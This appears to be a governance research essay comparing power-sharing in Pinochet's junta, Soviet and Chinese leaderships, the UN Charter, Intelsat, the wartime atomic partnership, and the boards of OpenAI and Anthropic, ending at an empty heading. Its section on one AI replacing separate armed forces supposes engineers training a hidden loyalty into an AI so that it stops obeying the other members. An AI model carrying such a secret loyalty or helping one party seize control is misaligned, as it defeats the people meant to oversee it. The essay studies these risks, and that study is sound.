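On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. Four men formed a junta: Augusto Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the national police.

Geddes and colleagues treat Pinochet as a leader who escaped the control of the plotters who picked him. He had joined the conspiracy late, and they reportedly chose him because he seemed unlikely to dominate them, but he quickly concentrated power. The political scientist Robert Barros disagrees. In *Personalization and Institutional Constraints*, he uses records of the junta's own decision-making to argue that Pinochet never reached the supremacy most accounts give him, and that the other commanders kept significant powers.

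Both descriptions are partly right. Pinochet ran the executive, commanded the largest force and controlled the secret police, and the index of personal rule measures powers of this kind. But a 1974 statute required the junta to legislate unanimously, so he couldn't change the law without the consent of the heads of the navy, the air force and the police, each of whom commanded his own armed men.

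The veto didn't protect Leigh personally. He opposed Pinochet's plans to prolong his own rule, and in July 1978 the other three junta members declared Leigh unfit to continue and removed him. Most of the air force's generals left with him. But the air force kept its seat, which went to Fernando Matthei, an air force general who had the same veto and took over command of the force.

The group then wrote a constitution, which voters approved in September 1980 in a plebiscite held under dictatorship. According to Barros's book *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), it took effect six months later. It gave Pinochet eight more years as president and left legislation to the commanders, who still had to agree unanimously. At the end of the eight years, the commanders would choose a single presidential candidate for voters to accept or reject.

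They chose Pinochet. But in 1985 a constitutional court that the regime had set up had ruled that an electoral tribunal must oversee the vote. On 5 October 1988 Pinochet lost by 56% to 44%. That night, before the government admitted defeat, Matthei told reporters that the opposition had won. By his account, he and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990 but remained head of the army until 1998.

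Sharing power seems to have prevented full capture in Chile, and the commanders helped to end their own rule by setting a date for the vote. But they also left rules that protected their side long afterwards. The constitution provided for unelected senators until Congress abolished their seats in 2005, and an electoral system that favoured the second-largest bloc lasted until 2015. Voters rejected replacement constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so Chile still uses a heavily amended version of the junta's text.

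The commanders agreed on a great deal, including keeping the left out of power, which probably made it easier to write lasting rules. Requiring unanimity protected each of them from Pinochet, but it did not protect the Chileans their forces were imprisoning and killing.

### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin's successors had a more urgent reason to fear one another. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took over a combined ministry that included the secret police and its own troops. His colleagues knew how Stalin had used the secret police. That June they had army officers arrest Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin, while tanks moved into Moscow in case his troops resisted. A court sentenced him to death in December.

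In June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, the other Soviet leaders had army officers arrest Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the security police. This resembles an example in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of coalition formation, in which members with power 3, 4 and 5 combine to remove a member with power 10 who could otherwise dominate them. The arrest succeeded because Beria didn't command the army; if he had, his colleagues would have had no force to send against him.

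Nikita Khrushchev, who ran the party apparatus, prevailed. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the small committee at the head of the party, tried to remove him. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do this, and the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, helped bring its members to Moscow in military planes. Khrushchev had promoted many of them, and they backed him. He expelled his main opponents and, four months later, dismissed Zhukov too.

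Khrushchev seemed to be moving towards what Svolik describes as established rule, but he never reached it. In October 1964 his colleagues secured the KGB head's cooperation, voted Khrushchev out and gave him a pension. Since Beria's fall, the leaders had stopped killing rivals who lost, which made it less dangerous to oppose a leader and less dangerous for a leader to give in.

The new leadership decided that one person should no longer be both head of the party and premier. Leonid Brezhnev took the party post and Alexei Kosygin became premier. Brezhnev gradually became dominant and took on the role of head of state in 1977, but Kosygin remained premier until 1980. Brezhnev reassured his colleagues by rarely dismissing anyone. The leaders' average age rose to about 70, and they put off economic reforms that several of them knew were needed.

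The Soviet leadership was no longer in danger of capture, but it was stuck in a compromise that lasted until its older members died. Brezhnev and the next two leaders died within two and a half years of each other. In 1985 the survivors chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and he changed more in six years than they had in twenty. If the members had lived much longer, or had chosen AI successors that shared their views, the compromise might have lasted indefinitely.

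### China's collective leadership

After Mao died in 1976, China's leaders also wanted to prevent a return to one-man rule. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping criticised concentrating power in individuals, and the 1982 constitution limited the president and premier to two consecutive terms. By the 2000s the Politburo Standing Committee, then a group of nine men, generally decided by consensus, and each member ran his own area of policy. Leaders over a certain age retired. Geddes and colleagues describe China's leadership in this period as unusually collegial, apart from a short time when Deng dominated.

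China's limits on its leaders were weaker than they looked. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and there were no formal term limits for the party's general secretary or for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who commands the army. Deng Xiaoping never held the top party post, but he and other veteran leaders forced out two general secretaries, in 1987 and 1989. Jiang Zemin kept control of the military commission for almost two years after he gave up the party leadership in 2002.

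The general secretary did face a check, but much of it came from older leaders with friends in the army, who would eventually be gone. *When Do Dictators Go It Alone?*, a 2021 conference paper that includes China among its cases, proposes that leaders personalise power when the previous generation of leaders fails to oversee them. Xi Jinping became both general secretary and chairman of the military commission in November 2012 because his predecessor, Hu Jintao, gave up both posts at once. Hu's departure left Xi without a supervisor, even though it looked like a success for orderly succession.

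At the same time, the post overseeing the police and courts lost its seat on the Standing Committee. Zhou Yongkang, the last man to hold both the post and a seat, received a life sentence for corruption in 2015. Xi's anti-corruption campaign also brought down two retired generals who had been vice-chairmen of the military commission. On 1 January 2018 the commission took sole command of the paramilitary police, which it had previously commanded jointly with the civilian government. Ten weeks later the National People's Congress abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions.

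The vote came after the changes in command, though it attracted much more attention. By then Xi was the only member of the Standing Committee who commanded armed men, so the others had little to threaten him with. It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with Xi's popularity in the party, or with a widespread view among its leaders that collective rule had allowed corruption and drift. Some of them may have wanted a stronger leader but not expected Xi to become as powerful as he did.

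### One AI in place of separate forces

The three cases suggest that formal equality does little to constrain a leader unless some of the people who hold weapons or intelligence files answer to someone else. Matthei could refuse Pinochet because he commanded the air force. The army could arrest Beria because he didn't control it, and Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him because they had the KGB's support. Control over staff matters as well as control over soldiers because, as Geddes and colleagues point out, a dictator who receives all the security services' reports knows more about his colleagues than they know about him or each other.

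Suppose a single AI system does the work of the soldiers, police and officials for the whole group. The members' separate powers (3, 4 and 5 in the model) become permissions in that system. If one member can give it orders alone, he has all the power. If it obeys only joint orders, no member has any force of his own, and each depends on the system continuing to follow the rules.

Geddes and colleagues argue that bargains in a new dictatorship last only while they are self-enforcing, because no third party will enforce them. An AI could improve on this by acting as the third party. It could refuse to carry out an illegal purge, and it could tell every member of the ruling group about each appointment and order, so that a leader couldn't accumulate power through small moves his allies failed to notice.

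But somebody has to decide what counts as illegal. Leigh's colleagues got around his veto by declaring him unfit rather than openly abolishing it, and an AI told to accept the group's interpretation of its own rules might have helped them remove him. If the rules let a majority make binding agreements among its members, the AI could also enforce a pact that makes it safe for them to expel someone. The founding agreement would have to forbid such pacts and give the final say on what the rules mean to someone who gained nothing from the pacts.

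Secret control of the AI would be more dangerous than Beria's command of troops. His colleagues knew about his troops and had time to enlist Zhukov and other officers against him. If one member or a few engineers trained a hidden loyalty into the AI, the others might find out only when it stopped obeying them, and they would then have no comparable force to call on. A chief executive whose staff train the system would be well placed to do this to a board.

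The members could instead each keep a separate AI and the forces it runs. This would preserve something like the balance in Chile, at least at first. This arrangement would protect them less if the AIs were all copies of the same model, since they would share any flaw or hidden loyalty. The balance could also change much faster than it did between an army and a navy. If the strongest member's AI improved enough to raise his power from 5 to 8 before the other two could react, he could expel them both.

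Separate forces also make coups easier. In *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, Geddes and colleagues observe that a leader's promise to share is credible when armed supporters can easily oust him, but the supporters' promise to back him if he shares may not be credible. Insiders removed two thirds of the 303 leaders Svolik studied. Such turnover may prevent one leader from ruling forever, but coups would be a dangerous way for a group that controls advanced AI to settle its disputes.

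A less dangerous way to keep some of the balance would be to divide the parts that a joint system needs to run among the members. Each could hold data centres or cryptographic keys on its own territory, guarded by its own people, and use its own AI systems to audit the shared one. No member acting alone could then use the shared system to attack the others, but each could slow it or shut it down. The members would have to make sure that the system could not run without those parts and that no one was secretly building replacements. Each member would also have a physical veto, which is much harder to take away than a vote, and could use it just as easily to block changes that everyone else wants.

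## Three alliances: the UN Charter, Intelsat and the wartime atomic partnership

Allied governments, like the members of a junta, have to enforce their own deals. But a government that loses an argument with its allies usually survives and can often leave the alliance.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 is a compromise that is very hard to change, because each of five countries can block any amendment. The members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, replaced its founding terms within nine years and ended American control. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use an atomic bomb without the other's consent, but by 1948 the United States could decide alone.

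These agreements were chosen because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often alliances freeze their terms, keep them open to change or come under one member's control. Estimating that would require listing comparable agreements before looking at how they ended. The United States was also the strongest member of all three, or close to it, and all three date from the same thirty years. They are more useful for seeing what each side could offer or threaten when the terms could have changed.

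### Who got a veto in 1945

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had 58 members at its peak, and almost all of them had a veto because decisions generally needed the agreement of every member present. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and then vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. According to *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023), wartime leaders concluded that the League had had too many vetoes.

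The great powers never seriously disagreed about keeping a veto for themselves. When American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, they argued about whether a great power should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. The Soviet Union rejected this rule because it expected to be outnumbered. The American, British and Soviet leaders compromised at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member of the Security Council would have to abstain from votes on settling its own disputes peacefully, but could veto any use of force, including force against itself.

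In *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was close to inevitable, because the US Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would have demanded the same. James agrees that there would have been no UN without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but thinks the rest could easily have been different. For a while, Roosevelt wanted to include Brazil. France, which still has a permanent seat, first signalled that it would not take one, then changed its mind as the founding conference approached, partly to keep the Council out of its colonial affairs.

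About fifty countries met in San Francisco that April. Many of the smaller ones objected to the veto, and Australia's Herbert Evatt suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. But the countries that had sponsored the draft could block amendments to it, including any that would weaken their veto. The American senator Tom Connally also told the delegates that the United States could simply form an alliance with Britain and Russia instead. In another debate he tore up a copy of the draft to show that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter.

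The relevant committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions, but the smaller countries kept the right to discuss a dispute without a great power's permission. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had tried to extend the veto to discussion, but Stalin told an American envoy that the matter was insignificant and gave way.

### Amending the Charter

Amending the UN Charter under Article 108 takes two steps. Two thirds of the General Assembly, where every country has one vote, must adopt the amendment. Two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it. An amendment could have ratifications from 192 of the 193 members and still fail, because a permanent member can block it simply by not ratifying it, even without voting against it.

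Article 109 offered the smaller countries the possibility of a conference to review the whole Charter. If none had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the Assembly had to consider calling one. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's eleven members could then call it, so no permanent member could veto the decision. But the conference's proposals would need the same ratifications as any other amendment.

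Scott (1954), in *Revision of the United Nations Charter*, reported that most governments supported a conference and that the best guesses for its date were 1956 or 1957. He thought it extremely unlikely that enough countries would ratify its proposals.

In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the date. The Soviet Union opposed a review, and other governments feared that a failed conference during the Cold War would deepen the divisions. The committee kept finding that the time wasn't right, and it stopped meeting in the late 1960s. Article 109 had set a deadline for discussing a review, but the permanent members lost nothing when no conference was held.

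Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman (2024) note in *How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter* that the Charter has been amended three times. The most important amendment, which the General Assembly adopted in 1963, raised the number of non-permanent seats on the Security Council from six to ten. Of the five permanent members, only China (then represented by the government in Taiwan) voted for it. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified it by 1965. Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN and wanted more seats, and none of the five wanted to be the one that refused them. The amendment also left the permanent members' vetoes unchanged. The other two amendments adjusted Article 109 to fit the larger Council and enlarged the Economic and Social Council.

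Members have changed more by reinterpreting the text. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, so some lawyers in the 1940s assumed that an abstention would defeat a motion. The Council came to treat neither abstention nor absence as a veto, which allowed it to pass resolutions on the Korean War in 1950 while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. That year the Assembly decided that it could take up a crisis itself when a veto blocked the Council. Since 2022 every veto has automatically led to a debate in the Assembly, although the Assembly can only recommend action.

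An AI that enforced the Charter might have closed off these routes. MacAskill's scheme for reloading an original AGI would allow it to go back to what the founders meant by "concurring votes", and it might then have told the Council in 1950 that its resolutions were void. Members can also disagree about who should interpret the text. When the smaller countries asked who would decide whether a question was procedural, and so exempt from the veto, the five permanent members answered that they could veto that decision too.

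### Intelsat's temporary majority

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some government-appointed directors, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. The US government at first considered a separate deal with each country. Pelton (2025), who worked for COMSAT in the 1960s, writes in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that the Europeans instead negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. Forethought reports that the Europeans had also considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough.

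The resulting treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), took effect in August 1964. It made COMSAT the system's manager and gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. New members would reduce the existing members' shares, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined share to 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

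That was enough to win any ordinary vote. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets and large contracts, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. At the start, this meant persuading at least one European country. If the members couldn't agree on certain early decisions within sixty days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States had insisted on bringing those three into the talks as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

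The Europeans accepted American control partly because it was supposed to be temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent terms by the beginning of 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. But the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. If the United States had refused every proposal, it could have kept its majority as long as the other members remained in Intelsat.

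The United States negotiated the permanent arrangements, and it started early. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, a collection of American papers, includes a contribution on them from October 1967, more than a year before the committee's report was due. Nearly all of Intelsat's 68 members attended the first conference in February 1969. Japan and Australia, two of the supposed counterweights, later proposed the compromise on which the final agreement was based. The new terms took effect three years late, on 12 February 1973, sixty days after the 54th of the 80 eligible governments had ratified them.

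### What the United States gave up

The new treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), based votes on how much each member used the system. It limited any one member of the governing board to 40% of the vote and divided any excess equally among the other members.

An important decision could pass with the support of at least four governors who held two thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes they held. The United States, with 40% of the votes, could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to help block the second.

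There were also two ways to ratify an amendment. Two thirds of the member states could ratify it if they held two thirds of the investment shares, or 85% of the states could do so whatever their shares. No member, including the United States, could block an amendment alone.

COMSAT's contract as manager ended after six years. The board had to begin studying permanent management within one year and report within four, and the member states had to choose a new structure within five. The six-year limit was more like a sunset clause than the 1964 deadline, because COMSAT's powers ended whether or not it liked the replacement.

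The treaty also let members withdraw on three months' notice, as the interim agreement had. They could set up their own satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, which could only make recommendations. Systems used solely for national security were exempt.

### Why it went along

Everybody expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the United States accepted less influence over Intelsat later in exchange for control at the start. Forethought argues that the early decisions mattered most to the Americans, who wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and high-orbit satellites that could serve poor countries. By the time the talks began in 1969, the United States had chosen the satellites and was about to achieve worldwide coverage.

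The United States also continued to need the other members' cooperation, because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end. Other governments decided whether to build a station in their countries or let anyone else build one. By February 1973, according to COMSAT, there were 65 stations in 49 countries. If members had left, the Americans and the other remaining members would have had fewer people to call. Governments also allocated radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote.

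Members jointly owned the satellites, and the interim treaty let them use inventions from new Intelsat contracts without paying royalties. This made it easier for other countries' companies to catch up. The main exception was rockets, which only the United States could supply and which the treaty's sharing rules didn't cover. When France and West Germany asked the United States to launch their Symphonie satellites, it agreed only on the condition that the satellites remain experimental. Europeans had more reason to replace American rockets than any of the shared technology. Pelton traces Europe's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat.

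Intelsat is a limited precedent for an AGI project. The United States gave up control of a telephone business that it expected others to enter anyway, and it kept its military satellites. MacAskill wants an AGI project to copy Intelsat, so he has to assume that a government would be equally willing to give up control of something far more powerful.

### Britain's say over the bomb

Britain led atomic research at first. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in October Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. The British thought they were ahead and responded coolly. Within a year the American project had overtaken theirs, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". In January 1943 the Americans stopped sharing most of what they knew.

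Churchill pressed Roosevelt for months to resume cooperation, and they signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. They promised that their governments would never use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In exchange, Britain let the American president decide its share of any postwar industrial benefits.

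The consent rule was used once, on 4 July 1945, when the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. By then the Americans had built the weapons and prepared to drop them, so Britain would have found it very hard to refuse.

The Quebec Agreement had no end date, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also signed a note promising full cooperation after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, this default was very favourable to Britain. But these were private promises between the two men, and by the end of July 1945 Roosevelt was dead and Churchill had lost an election. American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 note, so the British had to send them one.

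Congress knew about neither document when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The act put American atomic energy under a civilian commission and prohibited sharing atomic secrets with any other country, including Britain. It did not mention Britain's right to be asked before the United States used a bomb. Senior members of Congress learned of that right in May 1947 and were appalled. One of them was Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who, according to James, had been "thrilled" two years earlier by the American veto at the UN.

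Britain and the United States had been buying uranium ore from the Belgian Congo together and dividing it equally since 1946. Britain had far more than it could use, while American bomb factories were running short. Vandenberg and a colleague were prepared to hold up economic aid to Britain to get the ore and an end to the consent rule.

On 7 January 1948 the two governments agreed a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement never formally signed. Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have all the Congo's uranium production for two years, plus some of the British stockpile if necessary. In return, Britain regained the freedom to develop atomic power commercially, and the Americans promised to share information in nine areas. The British soon found they were getting less than they had hoped.

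Britain gave up the consent rule, which nobody had broken, in exchange for an American offer it had come to value more. Members of Nunnari's committees sold their votes to a veto player in much the same way. The right to be consulted about American bombs was worth little to Britain because the United States could ignore the answer.

### Getting some of it back

In the summer of 1948, about six months after the *modus vivendi*, American B-29 bombers arrived at bases in England. When President Truman appeared to suggest in November 1950 that he might use the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington. Truman assured him privately that he would consult Britain first but refused to put this in writing.

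Britain did better when it bargained over American use of its air bases. The Americans could drop a bomb without Britain's consent, but they needed British airfields to fly from. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision".

Britain had also decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. After it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, Congress amended the McMahon Act, and the two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958. Britain regained access to American secrets by showing that it could work them out for itself, but it never regained a veto over the use of American weapons.

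Britain had ten years to catch up because the United States chose not to stop it. A project with a decisive AI advantage could prevent a former partner from building a rival system, so a partner that lost its say might never get it back.

### Leverage that lasts

| | UN Charter | Intelsat | Atomic partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Members had to consider a review in 1955 | New terms due by 1970, in force in 1973 | None |
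| If nobody agreed on anything new | The Charter continued | The interim terms continued | The promises continued on paper, but the United States kept the bombs |
| Who gained from that | The five permanent members | The United States | The United States |
| The weaker side's alternative | Life without a UN, or outside it | Leave, and build rival satellites later | Build its own bomb |
| Physical assets | The great powers had the strongest armies | Shared satellites, American rockets, ground stations in many countries | American factories and bombs, shared supplies of ore |

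In all three cases the default favoured the strongest members, so it can't explain why Intelsat changed. The deadline can't explain it either, because Intelsat's members missed it and the treaty didn't penalise the United States for the delay. The treaty also had no way to break a deadlock after a missed deadline, unlike South Africa's interim constitution.

Intelsat's interim terms would formally have continued indefinitely by default, but that default was insecure because the system was valuable only while other countries took part, and they could leave in three months. An AI that enforced the founding terms and prevented members from leaving would have made the American majority much more durable. Such an AI might also have helped Britain, if it had refused to release a bomb without British consent. Britain's veto would then have been much more valuable in bargaining, though Britain might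 still have traded it away.

The kind of leverage mattered too. Britain's scientific lead lost its value once the Americans caught up, and its ore was useful mainly while they were short of it. Intelsat's foreign members had more lasting leverage because the Americans needed their ground stations every day.

America's allies would start with more leverage over an AGI project than they had over satellites, because the United States can't currently replace the machines made in the Netherlands or the chips made in Taiwan. But Forethought notes that this could change if the United States built its own industry, or once it had enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would then be much like Britain in 1948, with a valuable stock to trade but no continuing leverage over the project. If the members had divided the project's data centres among themselves, the allies would have more lasting leverage,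 like the countries with Intelsat's ground stations.

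## Boards that control leading AI companies

MacAskill and Hadshar expect the board of the first project to build AGI to have final authority over it by default. OpenAI's experience shows that a board with clear authority can still fail to enforce its decisions. In November 2023, its directors used their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back four days later. Their position was similar to that of Britain, which had a right of consent over the atomic bomb that it couldn't enforce. This single case can't show how often boards lose such fights.

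### Musk's offer of temporary control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By the summer of 2017 its leaders, Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had concluded that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Their emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI.

On 13 September Musk proposed that the first investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors. The other three founders would fill three seats, as long as ordinary shareholders kept electing them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, or about 16 if the board really ended up deciding the fate of the world. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree before a new one could be added.

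Enlarging the seven-member board would have required six votes, so Musk could have lost his majority only if at least three of his four appointees had voted in favor. His promise to give up control had no date and no penalty for breaking it, though the researchers could always have left.

Sutskever replied on 20 September for himself and Brockman. They worried that Musk would keep absolute control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time, and they didn't want a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email, they asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him and noted that his stated reasons had changed.

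Musk replied that he'd had enough, and that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. The nonprofit was the default, so it continued. Musk left its board in February 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with Altman as chief executive. The founders had prevented one of them from getting formal control, but had done little to limit what a chief executive could do in practice.

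### The vote to remove Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose their own successors and owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. A simple majority of them could dismiss the chief executive, and the board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the nonprofit's subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and the others reportedly couldn't agree on replacements. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other.

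On 17 November these four voted to remove Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chair. Had all nine seats been filled, four votes would not have been enough. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and explained little else.

The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to organise against them if he found out. They had therefore not won over the staff or Microsoft, which heard the news only minutes before the public. By contrast, the Soviet leaders who removed Khrushchev had first secured the cooperation of the head of the KGB. OpenAI's directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but by the weekend she was trying to bring Altman back. They replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch.

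Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go (Fortune, 2026), and Sutskever himself signed their letter. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the merger did not happen.

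On 21 November, Altman agreed to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman accepted an outside review and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

People still disagree about what prompted the dismissal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites the review's finding that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, while Fortune reports that safety was part of the reason. The two explanations overlap, since directors who don't trust what a chief executive tells them can't judge whether the company is being careful.

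### What the directors lacked

No court or shareholder overturned the vote. The review concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The directors gave way because OpenAI could lose most of what made it valuable. The staff could work elsewhere, and Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. She may have read the charter correctly, but a collapse would not have given the directors any control over what the staff built at Microsoft.

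The departure of most of the directors who had voted against Altman strengthened him, but he had not fully captured the board. The new directors still had the formal power to dismiss him, though they had just seen that trying to do so might backfire.

At OpenAI, the "many hands" that Claude's constitution counts on as a check were the employees, whose threat to resign protected Altman, the chief executive, from directors who were using their powers lawfully. If AI had been doing the employees' work, that threat would have meant little, and the result would have depended on whose orders the AI systems followed. The board might have enforced its decision the same evening, or Altman might have ignored it. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that a chief executive would win a similar dispute after AGI, but stronger evidence that a board's legal right to dismiss him would not settle the matter.

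### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over OpenAI. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

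Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Stokel-Walker adds that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

This committee can stop a single decision without dismissing anybody, which the 2023 board could not do. Staff would probably find a delayed release easier to accept than the loss of their chief executive. But unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

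Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it would be hard for them not to be dazzled by the potential profits. Two Foundation directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director only of the Foundation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

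The restructuring also ended the power of OpenAI's directors to decide alone that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights under the earlier deal did not extend to AGI. Since October 2025, an independent panel of experts has had to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods were to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

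In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI revised the deal again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI agreed to keep sharing revenue with it through 2030 regardless of technological progress. These changes made the panel's verdict much less important. The panel's role was to settle a question in the companies' contract, and it had no say over how anyone would use an AGI or who would control it.

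Musk had meanwhile sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had used a charity for private benefit. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and in May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the finding. The trial therefore left OpenAI's structure unchanged, and the two attorneys general influenced it more by negotiating than Musk did by suing.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

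Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they tried a different way of separating control from profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, in which the trustees would elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three out of five.

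Anthropic's trustees now elect four of the seven members of its board. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

If renewals also go by majority vote, any three trustees could replace the other two within a year. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of ruling groups, a group of five equally powerful members is unstable for this reason. The trustees have no spoils to divide, so they lack the model's motive for a purge, but a serious disagreement about AI might give them another.

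Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

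In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's founders gained a large block of votes when the company went public. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

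If most of the founders can't agree on how to use this share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Deadlock would let outsiders decide, so the founders have a strong reason to agree. Lichtenberg explains that the share disappears once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

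KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover through elections harder. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Trust's stock, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Anthropic says it aims to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

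### A narrow majority

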